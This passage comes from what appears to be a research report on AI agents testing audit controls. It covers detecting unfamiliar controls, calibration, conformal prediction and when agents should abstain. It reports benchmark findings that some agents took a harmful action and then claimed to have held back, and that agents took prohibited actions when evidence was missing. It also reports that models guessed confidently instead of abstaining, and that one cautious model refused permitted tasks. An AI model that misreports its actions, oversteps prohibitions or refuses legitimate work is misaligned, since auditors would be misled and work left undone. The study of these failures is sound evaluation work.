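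Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted out-of-distribution detection to language models by treating the choice of each next word as a classification. They report strong accuracy at detecting errors in reasoning tasks, using a single answer and no extra training. But a score based on word choice may not reveal an unfamiliar control, because a sentence such as "A manager approved the change" is predictable even when it is false.

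### Distance from known cases

Other methods use a model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts an input. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the average representation μ_c of each known class c and a matrix Σ that describes how the representations vary around those averages. The score for a new case with representation z is

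M = max over c of −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

One detection method uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a new case lies from familiar ones, giving more weight to differences in directions where familiar cases vary little. In one comparison, it caught 90.9% of unfamiliar images, while the best earlier method caught 45.6%. Both methods accepted 95% of familiar images.

The Mahalanobis method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They scale every representation to length 1 and measure the distance from the new case to its k-th nearest neighbour in a reference set of familiar cases. A distance above a threshold triggers an alert. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to set the threshold without examples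 of unfamiliar cases. The same distance is computed for every reference case, and with 1,000 reference cases and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest.

A distance-based check requires the model's internal representations, which closed models do not expose, as *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) points out. An audit firm could instead use a separate open model to represent its control descriptions, with the controls on which it has tested the agent as the reference set. The distance would then show how far a control is from those the firm has tested, but not how far it is from the closed model's training data, which the firm cannot see.

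A firm that fine-tunes an open model has more options. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on familiar text can improve detection. It also describes a method that compares how probable a text is under the model before and after fine-tuning. If the text has become much more probable, it likely resembles the firm's examples.

### Disagreement between answers

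Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put the same question to a model ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. They then grouped the answers by meaning, placing two together if each implied the other. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

If ten runs on one control produce six passes, three fails and one "not enough evidence", semantic entropy (H) is about 0.90. If all ten runs pass the control, H is 0. Across 30 combinations of older models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without taking meaning into account.

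A simpler approach is to ask the agent to state its confidence as a percentage. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which adds this request to the agent's final prompt. The table compares what each method needs.

| Method | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Probability of the top answer | Output probabilities |
| Energy score | Overall size of the logits | Logits |
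| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the nearest class average | Internal representations and labelled reference cases |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance from the k-th closest known case | Internal representations and reference cases |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings across repeated answers | An ordinary interface and several runs |
| Stated confidence | The percentage the model gives | An ordinary interface and one run |

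### Errors that repeat every time

Farquhar and colleagues caution that their method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. If an agent makes a particular error in 30% of independent runs, the probability that ten runs all contain it is 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. But if the agent's plan leaves out the bypass log every time, all ten runs pass the control and the entropy is zero.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning, detects errors that the model repeats. For each question that a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all of them meant the same as the first. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores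 fell below that when the wrong answers tended to vary less than the right ones.

Larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If newer models follow the same pattern, repeated runs will catch a shrinking share of the errors that remain. The questions were trivia and school science, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters, so these results are only suggestive for current audit agents. Still, the best model in FinancialAuditBench failed six tasks on all eight attempts, though not necessarily with the same error each time.

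A different model may help detect self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that use a model's internal state to tell right answers from wrong ones. On science questions with self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe of that model's own state had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.874 for a probe of Llama-3.1-70B's state as it processed the same answers.

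The second probe needs no access to the model that wrote the answers, so a firm could use an open model to check a closed agent's drafts. But the firm would need many past conclusions that people had marked right or wrong. Probes also generally did worse on datasets they weren't trained on, so a probe trained on familiar clients may be weakest at a new client.

### Scores for whole agent runs

Confidence is harder to measure for an agent's run, which can contain dozens of steps, than for a single answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on simulated customer service, where an agent talks to a user and looks things up in a database. The paper tried to predict whether each run would succeed from the model's word probabilities, the entropy of those probabilities, and the model's stated confidence. The AUROCs ranged from 0.47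 to 0.69, and many were close to 0.5, the level of chance.

They add that most leading models do not consistently provide output probabilities, and that repeating long runs is prohibitively expensive. Cost may be less of an obstacle in audits. GPT-6 Astra cost $2.96 per workpaper at medium effort in FinancialAuditBench. At that price, ten runs on each of 400 controls would cost about $12,000. A firm might well pay that for a large client if repeated runs caught the important errors.

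In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the run, which is when an audit agent drafts its conclusion.

Reliable confidence at each step would not be enough to tell whether the whole run is right. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each of ten steps could complete as few as 50% of runs without an error, if no run contains more than one error, or as many as 95%, if the same runs go wrong at every step.

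Training can improve an agent's confidence scores. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), untrained agents' confidence scores had an AUROC of about 0.52 in three text simulations, including the shopping and household environments described earlier. Training that rewarded confidence for matching outcomes raised the AUROC to 0.80 in the shopping environment and about 0.69 in the household one. An audit firm would need the improvement to carry over to a client that supplied no training examples, which is a harder test.

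The AUROC also depends on how correctness is judged. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) used stored experience to estimate GPT-5.4's confidence at each step of tasks on live websites. The AUROC was 0.76 when fixed rules judged the steps and 0.67 when a language model judged them. In an audit, if auditors disagreed about whether a control was adequate, the AUROC would likewise depend on whose judgment was used.

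### Familiar words, unfamiliar meaning

These agent studies test whether a score predicts mistakes, which is different from detecting unfamiliarity, since an agent can judge a strange control correctly and still make mistakes on ordinary receivables. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the whole field confuses the two. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits best, so the classifier can be certain that one label fits better than the others even when none of them fits.

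Distance-based detection has a related weakness, because a model learns features that help with its training task, and these may not distinguish unfamiliar cases. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score, which measures distance, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem. Language models train on much broader material than these image classifiers, so the figure doesn't apply to them, but the reasoning applies to any detector whose features come from a narrower task.

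A distance score could miss the most dangerous kind of novelty while raising alerts about the mildest. New controls are often described in ordinary words. "Two colleagues approve every change before release" could refer to approvals recorded in tickets or to a code repository that blocks unapproved changes, and a model might represent both almost identically. The "approved" marks on the software company's list of feature ideas look even more familiar. A ticket system in Portuguese may look distant, but the agent can test it in the usual way.

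### When detection is impossible

A better score can't always solve this. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied methods that learn only from familiar cases. They call detection learnable if a method's expected error approaches the lowest error its set of rules allows as the number of familiar examples grows. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar cases under consideration.

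One of their impossibility results concerns overlap, where the same input can come from a familiar or an unfamiliar source. Suppose a detector receives only a name, a date and the word "approved", and that this record could come from a ticket at a known company or from the list of feature ideas. Let α be the share of records that come from the list. A rule that accepts all such records is wrong about a share α of them, and a rule that flags them all is wrong about 1 − α. Fang and colleagues prove that learning requires

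min R_α = (1 − α) · min R_in + α · min R_out,

where R_in is a rule's error rate on familiar cases, R_out its error rate on unfamiliar cases, and R_α its overall error rate. Each minimum is over all the available rules. Here the right side is zero, because accepting everything makes no errors on familiar records and flagging everything makes none on unfamiliar ones. But no single rule does both. If 5% of the records come from the list, the left side is 0.05, so the condition fails. Collecting more tickets would not help, because they contain no information about the list.

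Under the general theorem, detection is not learnable if familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap and the available rules could bring each error rate to zero separately. So no method can learn to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar case unless all its rules divide cases into familiar and unfamiliar in the same way.

Removing the overlap is not always enough. Detection across all non-overlapping combinations is still not learnable under three conditions:

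- The set of rules has a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility used earlier in the bound on error rates.
- For every possible input, at least one rule would flag it as unfamiliar.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept as familiar.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet the first condition. Fang, Li and colleagues proved similar results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), so the problem does not come from the choice of threshold.

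Other theorems show that detection can succeed when only finitely many inputs are possible and the rules are flexible enough. Under some technical assumptions, it can also succeed when a fixed minimum distance separates unfamiliar cases from familiar ones, in which case the nearest-neighbour method works. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a weaker definition of learning, which sets no advance limit on the number of examples needed. Under this definition, a minimum distance is enough, as is a lack of overlap combined with a sufficiently smooth distribution of either the familiar or the unfamiliar cases. A lack of overlap alone is still not enough.

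These theorems rule out a universal detector, but one built for a particular firm could still be useful. The theorems also suggest how to build it. The word "approved" alone can't separate tickets from feature ideas, but it might when combined with the name of its source and the date of the first code.

### 54 alerts for 20 unfamiliar controls

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when few controls are unfamiliar to the agent. Suppose an organisation has 400 controls, 20 of them unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80% of the unfamiliar controls and 10% of the familiar ones. It then flags 16 unfamiliar controls and 38 familiar ones, so about 70% of its alarms are false.

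| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Familiar | 38 | 342 | 380 |
| Total | 54 | 346 | 400 |

Only 16 of the 54 alerts, or about 30%, are right. The detector is still useful, because a person can find most of the unfamiliar controls by checking 54 instead of 400. But after a few dozen false alarms, reviewers may start to dismiss alerts without looking.

The four missed controls may matter more. A detector tends to miss the cases that look most familiar, and that apparent familiarity may also mislead the agent. A reviewer who sees no alert may then check the agent's conclusion less carefully.

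The assumed detector is also much better than the confidence scores measured on agents. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar controls followed bell curves of equal spread, catching 80% of unfamiliar controls with a 10% false-alarm rate would require an AUROC of about 0.93. Oh and colleagues found AUROCs of at most 0.69 for predicting success. At 0.69 and the same false-alarm rate, a detector would catch only about six of the 20 unfamiliar controls, and the reviewer would still have 38 false alarms to check.

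At a company where 200 of the 400 controls were unfamiliar, the same detector would raise 180 alerts, 160 of them correct, but it would miss 40 unfamiliar controls instead of four. A firm therefore can't judge a detector by the share of its alerts that prove correct, since that share depends heavily on the client.

### Warning signs in the audit data

An audit also produces evidence of novelty that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Lin and colleagues point out that examining a model cannot show how much uncertainty comes from its tools and surroundings. Ordinary software can check for some of this uncertainty without access to the model. The table gives five signals, with examples from the company without tickets.

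| Signal | Example | Novelty it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No match in the firm's control library | No entry for a review block that software enforces | Mechanism or control objective |
| Expected fields absent | No ticket number or tester's name | Records or mechanism |
| Evidence of a type never tested | A log of bypasses | Records or mechanism |
| Sudden change in the exception rate | 25 exceptions in a sample of 25 | Mechanism or local meaning |
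| Unexpected structure from a tool | Exactly 100 records and a link to more | Tools and interfaces |

The library check needs entries that describe how each control works as well as its purpose. If the library describes a control only as "a second person approves changes", the repository's block will match and raise no alert. The matching program must also be able to return "no match".

Software can easily detect missing fields and new types of evidence if the firm keeps a list of what its test cases contained. But the alert doesn't show the cause. If the tester's name is missing, it could mean that the company uses a different mechanism, that someone renamed the column, or that nobody tested the change. The last is a real exception, so the agent should not treat a missing field as proof that the control is merely new.

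Suppose that 2% of changes at earlier clients were exceptions. If the new client had the same rate, a random sample of 25 would contain four or more exceptions only about 0.14% of the time. Four exceptions would therefore be good evidence that something differs, though the control may just be failing. A sample with no exceptions would occur about 60% of the time, so it would be unremarkable. The exception rate is therefore much more useful for catching false exceptions than false passes.

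An unexpected structure can show that the agent has collected only part of the evidence. If a tool returns 100 changes and the company's release records list 1,200, comparing the totals exposes the problem, provided they come from different sources.

Local meaning is the hardest kind of novelty to catch, because the "approved" marks would match the library, fill every expected field and produce no exceptions. Checking the order of events might still catch the problem. If most approvals came weeks before anyone wrote the code, they probably do not refer to the code. But someone has to think of that check in advance, and it would miss a case where the dates happened to fall in the normal order.

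Using several signals together covers more kinds of novelty but also adds false alarms. If each of five independent signals has a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will flag about 23% of familiar controls (1 − 0.95⁵). Lowering each rate to 1% reduces the combined rate to about 5%, but the signals then miss more unfamiliar controls. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* adapts a statistical method for combining tests from out-of-distribution detection to language models. A firm could take a similar approach with its audit signals, but it would first have to measure each signal's false-alarm rate on clients it already knows.

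## Will an agent decline to conclude when it should?

An alert about an unfamiliar control is useful only if the agent, or the software around it, then withholds the conclusion. The agent can abstain, which means declining to conclude and saying what is missing, or escalate, which means handing the case to a human auditor with the evidence gathered so far. Schindler (2026) argues in *The most useful question about AI in audit* that whether an audit can be defended depends on knowing which answers to return to a person.

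An agent can notice a problem and still not stop. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents some tasks in which the reason to stop appeared only partway through, in a reply from a tool. In 74% of the cases where agents failed to abstain, they had already received that reply. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar failure in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The models internally registered that a problem was unsolvable but still didn't decline to answer it.

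### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of cases on which an agent gives a conclusion, and selective error is the share of those conclusions that are wrong. If an agent concludes on 300 of 400 controls and gets 12 wrong, its coverage is 75% and its selective error is 4%. Neither figure means much alone, since an agent can avoid nearly all errors by concluding on almost nothing.

A confidence threshold is the usual way to reduce wrong answers at the expense of answering fewer questions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured this trade-off on 500 short factual questions, using 12 versions of four small open models. Each model assessed whether its own answer was correct, and a program adjusted that assessment to match how often such answers had proved right. The program then released only the answers whose adjusted assessment was above a threshold.

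| Threshold | Coverage | Error among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 29% |
| 75% | 17% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% | 11% |

At the strictest threshold, only about 20 of the 500 questions got an answer. A stronger model would keep more of its answers, but raising the threshold never increases any model's coverage. It reduces error only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Many of the confidence scores that researchers have measured on whole agent runs were close to chance at separating the two. With such scores, a stricter threshold discards right and wrong conclusions at similar rates, so the error rate hardly changes.

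### How sure is sure enough?

The right threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Let p be the probability that the agent's conclusion is right, C the cost of a wrong conclusion and R the cost of a human review. Concluding has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so the agent should conclude only if

(1 − p)C < R, or equivalently p > 1 − R/C.

Suppose a wrong conclusion costs £10,000 and a review costs £200. The agent should conclude without a review only if it is more than 98% confident (1 − 200/10,000). At 97% confidence, the expected cost of an error is £300, which is more than the £200 review, so the firm should pay for the review.

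The rule assumes that the reviewer always gets the answer right and that the firm can put a price on a mistake, which is hard to do. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) scored legal research tools in a similar way. Demir knew of no empirical estimate of what a wrong citation costs relative to an unnecessary review, so the study tried ratios of 1, 5 and 10, compared with 50 in the audit example.

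The confidence threshold should also depend on which error the agent risks making. A false pass might cost £10,000, while a false exception might cost only £500 because it is easier to catch. The agent would then need 98% confidence to pass a control but only 60% to report an exception.

### When 99% means 80%

The stopping rule works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose the agent reports 99% confidence on each of 100 controls but is right on only 80. At 99% confidence, the expected cost of concluding is £100 per control, which is less than the £200 cost of a review, so the agent concludes every time. The actual expected cost is 0.2 × £10,000 = £2,000 per control. Over the 100 controls, errors cost the firm £200,000, while reviews would have cost £20,000.

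Underconfidence is much cheaper than overconfidence. An agent that states 90% confidence but is right 99% of the time sends every case to review, at £200 each, when concluding would have cost an average of £100. With these costs, a firm that is unsure about its agent's calibration should prefer too little confidence to too much.

An agent calibrated on familiar cases may not be well calibrated on different ones. Moon adjusted the models' confidence using TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied the same adjustment to PopQA, whose questions range from popular subjects to obscure ones. With a threshold of 75%, the program released answers to 29% of the PopQA questions, but fewer than 75% of those answers were right, so it would have scored better by answering nothing. Adjusting on PopQA instead made the program too cautious on TriviaQA. An agent calibrated on straightforward clients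 may therefore be overconfident at a difficult one. These were small models answering trivia, so the size of the effect may be quite different in audits.

A model's confidence can also stay high when its input contains nothing relevant to the question. Demir cites this finding about Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text.

### Conformal prediction

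Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers and limits how often the set leaves out the right one. It works even if the agent's confidence is poorly calibrated.

Suppose a firm has 499 past controls on which auditors have established the correct conclusion, either "pass" or "fail". For each control, the firm computes a score s, equal to 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the correct conclusion. A high score means that the agent did badly. The firm chooses a tolerated error rate α, sorts the n scores from smallest to largest, and takes as its cutoff q the score in position

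k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 499 and α = 2%, that is the 490th score. For a new control, the answer set contains every conclusion whose score would be at most q.

If q is 0.7, the set includes every conclusion to which the agent gives a probability of at least 30%. When the agent gives "pass" 96% and "fail" 4%, the set contains only "pass", and the agent can conclude. When it gives them 65% and 35%, the set contains both, and the agent should escalate. An agent that was badly overconfident on the past controls will have some high scores, which raise q and put more conclusions in the sets.

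The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the correct conclusion) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the past controls and the new one would be equally probable in any order. The new control's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 500th, so it has at least a 98% chance of being among the lowest 490. Statisticians call this probability "coverage" too. A set containing both "pass" and "fail" counts as a success, even though it gives the auditor no conclusion.

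A 98% conformal guarantee is weaker than the 98% confidence that the stopping rule requires. A set with both conclusions is never wrong, so all the errors fall on the cases where the agent does conclude. If it concludes on 40% of controls, its selective error could be as high as 0.02/0.40 = 5%. At £10,000 per error, that is an expected cost of £500 per conclusion, which is more than the cost of a review.

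### Why a new client breaks the guarantee

At a new client, the scores may follow a different pattern. Suppose 20 of the software company's controls rely on records that mean something else there, like the "approved" marks on its list of feature ideas. The agent might give "pass" a score of 96% for each of them. Every set would contain only "pass", and all 20 could be wrong. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because its assumption no longer holds.

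Even a control from an ordinary new client is not exchangeable with the 499 controls if those come from ten other clients, because controls at one company tend to resemble each other. A firm could instead draw one control at random from each past client and treat the new client as another draw from the same population. For α = 2%, it would need at least 49 past clients, because with fewer, the position k would exceed the number of scores. The guarantee would also hold only on average across clients, so the errors could all occur at the few most unusual ones.

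A standard repair for covariate shift, a change in the mix of cases, is to give each past case x the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

so that cases common at the new client count for more. Suppose software enforced 10% of the past controls and enforces all of them at the new client. Each past control of that type gets a weight of 10, and the rest get zero. The method can still work, although only about 50 of the 499 past controls now contribute.

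If software enforced none of the past controls, the denominator is zero, the weight is undefined, and the firm has no score to multiply. A program that estimates weights from the records may still give large but finite weights to the ticket-based controls that look most similar, and its output will look normal. A careful version of the method puts all the weight on the new case and returns a set containing every possible conclusion, which amounts to an escalation. Reweighting also can't correct for evidence whose meaning varies locally, because it assumes that the same evidence calls for the same conclusion everywhere.

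### Tests that reward guessing

Conformal prediction and thresholds are applied from outside the model, but many agents have to decide for themselves whether to answer. The way developers test models may make them more likely to answer.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one could give partial credit. A developer who optimises a model for such scores trains it to guess. FinancialAuditBench doesn't reward agents for reporting gaps either.

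Their proposal is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p > t. This is the stopping rule in another form. For a target of 98%, the penalty is 49 points. In the audit example, a right conclusion saves a £200 review, and a wrong one saves £200 but costs £10,000, a net loss of £9,800, or 49 times £200.

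Telling a model the target may not be enough. Moon reports that in a later case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models did abstain more as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90% all four would have scored better by never answering. The small open models in Moon's own experiments hardly responded to the target. At a target of 75%, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered abstention slightly, by less than one percentage point. An agent that abstains often may therefore not be abstaining on the right cases.

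Training didn't reliably fix this. Moon trained one model to answer only above a stated target, and at a target of 75% it answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to more than 93%. A firm is safer putting its threshold in software it controls, though that software still needs calibrated confidence.

### Do newer models abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had false premises, some had no known answer, and others lacked necessary information. The researchers made the last type by deleting the background from maths and science problems, leaving only the final question.

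Larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even though that training made them more accurate on answerable problems. They often expressed doubt or invented the missing facts in their written reasoning, then gave a definite answer. Instructions describing when to abstain helped. All these models are now old, and the language model that judged the answers agreed with human labels only 88% of the time.

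Current models differ widely in how often they decline to answer instead of answering wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. The net score deducts wrong answers but not refusals, which implies that Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered about 9%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that share was only 4%. A low rate doesn't necessarily indicate a strong model, since the third-lowest belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small one.

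Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the earlier Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer in 72.6% of the cases it didn't get right, though that was on an older set of questions. None of these rates carries over directly to audits, where the agent has documents to consult, but they do show how demanding the stopping rule is. An agent that got 12 in 100 conclusions wrong would cost the example firm £120,000, six times the cost of reviewing all 100.

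Demir's experiment more closely resembles matching an unfamiliar control to a firm's library. Each of 5,314 items contained a passage from a US court opinion that cited a case, and the model had to choose what that case had decided. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct option with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" became correct. Six text-generating models still chose one of the listed options in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of those items. Jev did so in 30%, but it rejected the correct option in 26% of the items that had one, compared with under 8% for each of the other six. The text-generating models ran at low reasoning settings, and higher settings might change the result.

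### Agents with missing evidence

Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of office and online tasks for AgentAbstain. One version in each pair is safe to complete, and the other contains a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask a question. In one task, the agent must confirm that a presentation is the approved 2024 draft before writing a briefing from it. In the version where it should stop, the file lists its version as 2024, but the official registry lists 2025.

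An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and abstained on 59.1% of those they should not have completed. Models that could do a task were no more likely to abstain from its altered version. Models scored lowest on conflicting evidence, averaging 28%, and highest on missing tools, averaging 67%. The low score on conflicting evidence is a bad sign for local meaning, where an agent has to notice that two sources disagree, though newer models may do better.

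*EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for information they lack. In one of its 300 task pairs, a request to pay $42,800 is prohibited if the approver's limit is $30,000 and permitted if it is $50,000. The researchers hid facts such as this limit from the agent's ordinary tools, but in some runs they also provided an audit tool that would return every hidden fact on request. The table shows results for four of the ten models, in percent.

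| Model | Completed permitted task, all facts visible | Took prohibited action, all facts visible | Took it with facts hidden | Took it when able to ask | Asked, then got both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 51.0 | 3.0 | 21.0 | 3.0 | 30.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0 | 5.3 | 33.3 | 15.3 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.3 | 4.0 | 45.7 | 9.3 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.0 | 77.3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 3.8 |

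The figures for hidden facts count a task as failed if the agent took the prohibited action in any run with facts missing, so they overstate how often a single run fails. GPT-6-Luna was the most cautious, but it often refused permitted tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the best use of the audit tool. Qwen3-14B completed 94.7% of permitted tasks when it could ask for the hidden facts, but it obtained them first in only 15.4%. In an audit, most of those completed tasks would be passes that happened to be right but lacked supporting evidence. GPT-6-Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are the fast, cheaper models in their families, so larger ones may behave differently.

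Missing evidence may be more dangerous when the client vouches for it than when the client says nothing. In one experiment in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), the person making the request said that someone had already checked a missing record and found it satisfactory. This claim had a larger effect on whether agents acted than the record's absence did. An audit agent could face the same situation when a client's manager says that the bypass log is fine but doesn't supply it.

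### Too many escalations

An agent can also escalate so much that reviewers stop reading. In the example, a needless review costs £200 and a false pass £10,000, so the firm could accept up to 49 needless reviews for each one that prevents a false pass. But this assumes that the reviewer examines the fiftieth case as carefully as the first. If reviewers catch only a share d of the errors sent to them, the agent should conclude when

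(1 − p) · d · C < R.

If reviewers catch every error (d = 1), the threshold is 98%. If they are tired and catch only 40%, it falls to 95%, because each escalation is less likely to catch an error. Lowering the threshold saves review time but lets more errors through, so it is better to keep d high by sending reviewers fewer and clearer cases.

One way to do this is to group escalations by cause. At the software company, the 25 missing tickets all raise the same question of how the company approves changes, and an agent that sends 25 separate alerts leaves the reviewer to group them. The agent can also look for missing evidence before it escalates. With the audit tool available in EpiSEM-Bench, all ten models took fewer prohibited actions and nine also completed more permitted tasks, so better evidence can reduce both errors and needless refusals.

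A second model can help choose which cases need a person. When Demir accepted the best text-generating model's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell by half, but every disagreement went to review. A fixed cap on escalations is riskier. If half of a client's controls are unfamiliar, an agent may be right to escalate that half, and a cap based on earlier clients would force it to guess.

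### What to write instead of a conclusion

Some abstentions are of little use to a reviewer. In 17.8% of the AgentAbstain runs that called for abstention, the agent took no harmful action but never said that it was declining or why. In another 2.6%, it took the harmful action and then claimed to have held back. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) warns that people use audit assistants' output to decide whether to investigate further or sign off, so an answer that hides a gap misdirects the review.

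Models seldom volunteer this information. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. When a question didn't make clear what it referred to, only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. A firm therefore needs to require specific entries in the workpaper. Suppose the agent at the software company has the review records but not the bypass log or the history of the repository's settings. It could write:

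| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| What the agent sought | Evidence that two people other than the author reviewed each of the year's 1,200 changes before release |
| What it found | Two signed reviews for 1,194 changes, and settings that required two reviews on the day of the test |
| What is missing | The reason for each of the six bypasses, any later reviews of those changes, and the history of the settings |
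| Which conclusion is blocked | Whether the control operated effectively throughout the year |

The last entry should be as narrow as the evidence allows. The agent can still report that 1,194 changes had two reviews, so nobody needs to repeat that work. The reviewer also knows which records to request. If the entry said only "insufficient evidence to conclude", the reviewer would have to start the test again.

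## How can an agent be tested on unfamiliar controls before it is used?

To measure how often an agent errs on unfamiliar controls, and whether it abstains when it should, a firm has to test it on some for which people already know the right answer. Unfamiliar controls may also be harder than ordinary ones, so the test has to vary how familiar a control is and keep everything else the same. Nobody appears to have published such a test for audit agents, but researchers who evaluate other AI systems have developed most of the methods it needs.

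### Keeping whole companies out of training

The firm first needs held-out environments, which are organisations or systems kept entirely out of training and tuning and used only for testing. Pooling all the old workpapers and setting aside a random tenth is a mistake, because the same client's documents can end up in both training and the test. If one client supplied 300 tickets, about 270 would go into training, so the agent would already have seen the approvers, policy and ticket format that appear in the 30 test tickets.

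*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, 2026) reports a similar effect from "semantic duplicates", training examples that restate a test question in different words. Fine-tuning on duplicates from a benchmark raised accuracy on its held-out questions by up to 22 percentage points, and by 10 or 11 points when duplicates were about as common as in real training data. Most of the gain disappeared on other benchmarks that tested similar concepts. A firm that splits its data by document could see a similar gain in its test score and lose it at the next client.

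Splitting by both client and control family is better, and it gives four kinds of test case. A control family is a group of controls that work in the same way, such as approval by ticket.

| | Control family used in training | Control family held out |
|---|---|---|
| **Client used in training** | Nothing new | New control at a known company |
| **Client held out** | Known control at a new company | New control at a new company |

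If errors rise in the right-hand column but hardly differ between the rows, the agent has trouble with new kinds of control rather than with new companies.

Tuning includes any change people make after seeing results. When someone studies a failure on a held-out case and rewrites the agent's instructions, that case is no longer a fair test. The firm therefore needs one held-out set for development and a second that a separate team keeps sealed until the final decision. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a similar US government programme that tests volunteered models on data their developers haven't seen.

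### One control failure in two forms

A matched pair is two test cases that share a control objective and a planted defect but differ in one respect, such as the mechanism. Testers can build one from the example of the software company without tickets.

Both versions describe the same company, with the same staff and the same 1,200 changes to its billing program on the same dates. The policy requires two people other than the author to approve a change before release. In an emergency, they may review it after release, by the end of the next working day. As in the original example, four of the six changes that went live without prior approval were routine changes to the revenue calculation, and nobody reviewed them. The other two were emergency changes, which colleagues reviewed the next morning.

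| Element | Ticket version | Repository version |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of changes | Release log with 1,200 entries | The same log |
| Evidence of approval | A ticket with a tester, two approvers and dates | Two signed reviews attached to the change |
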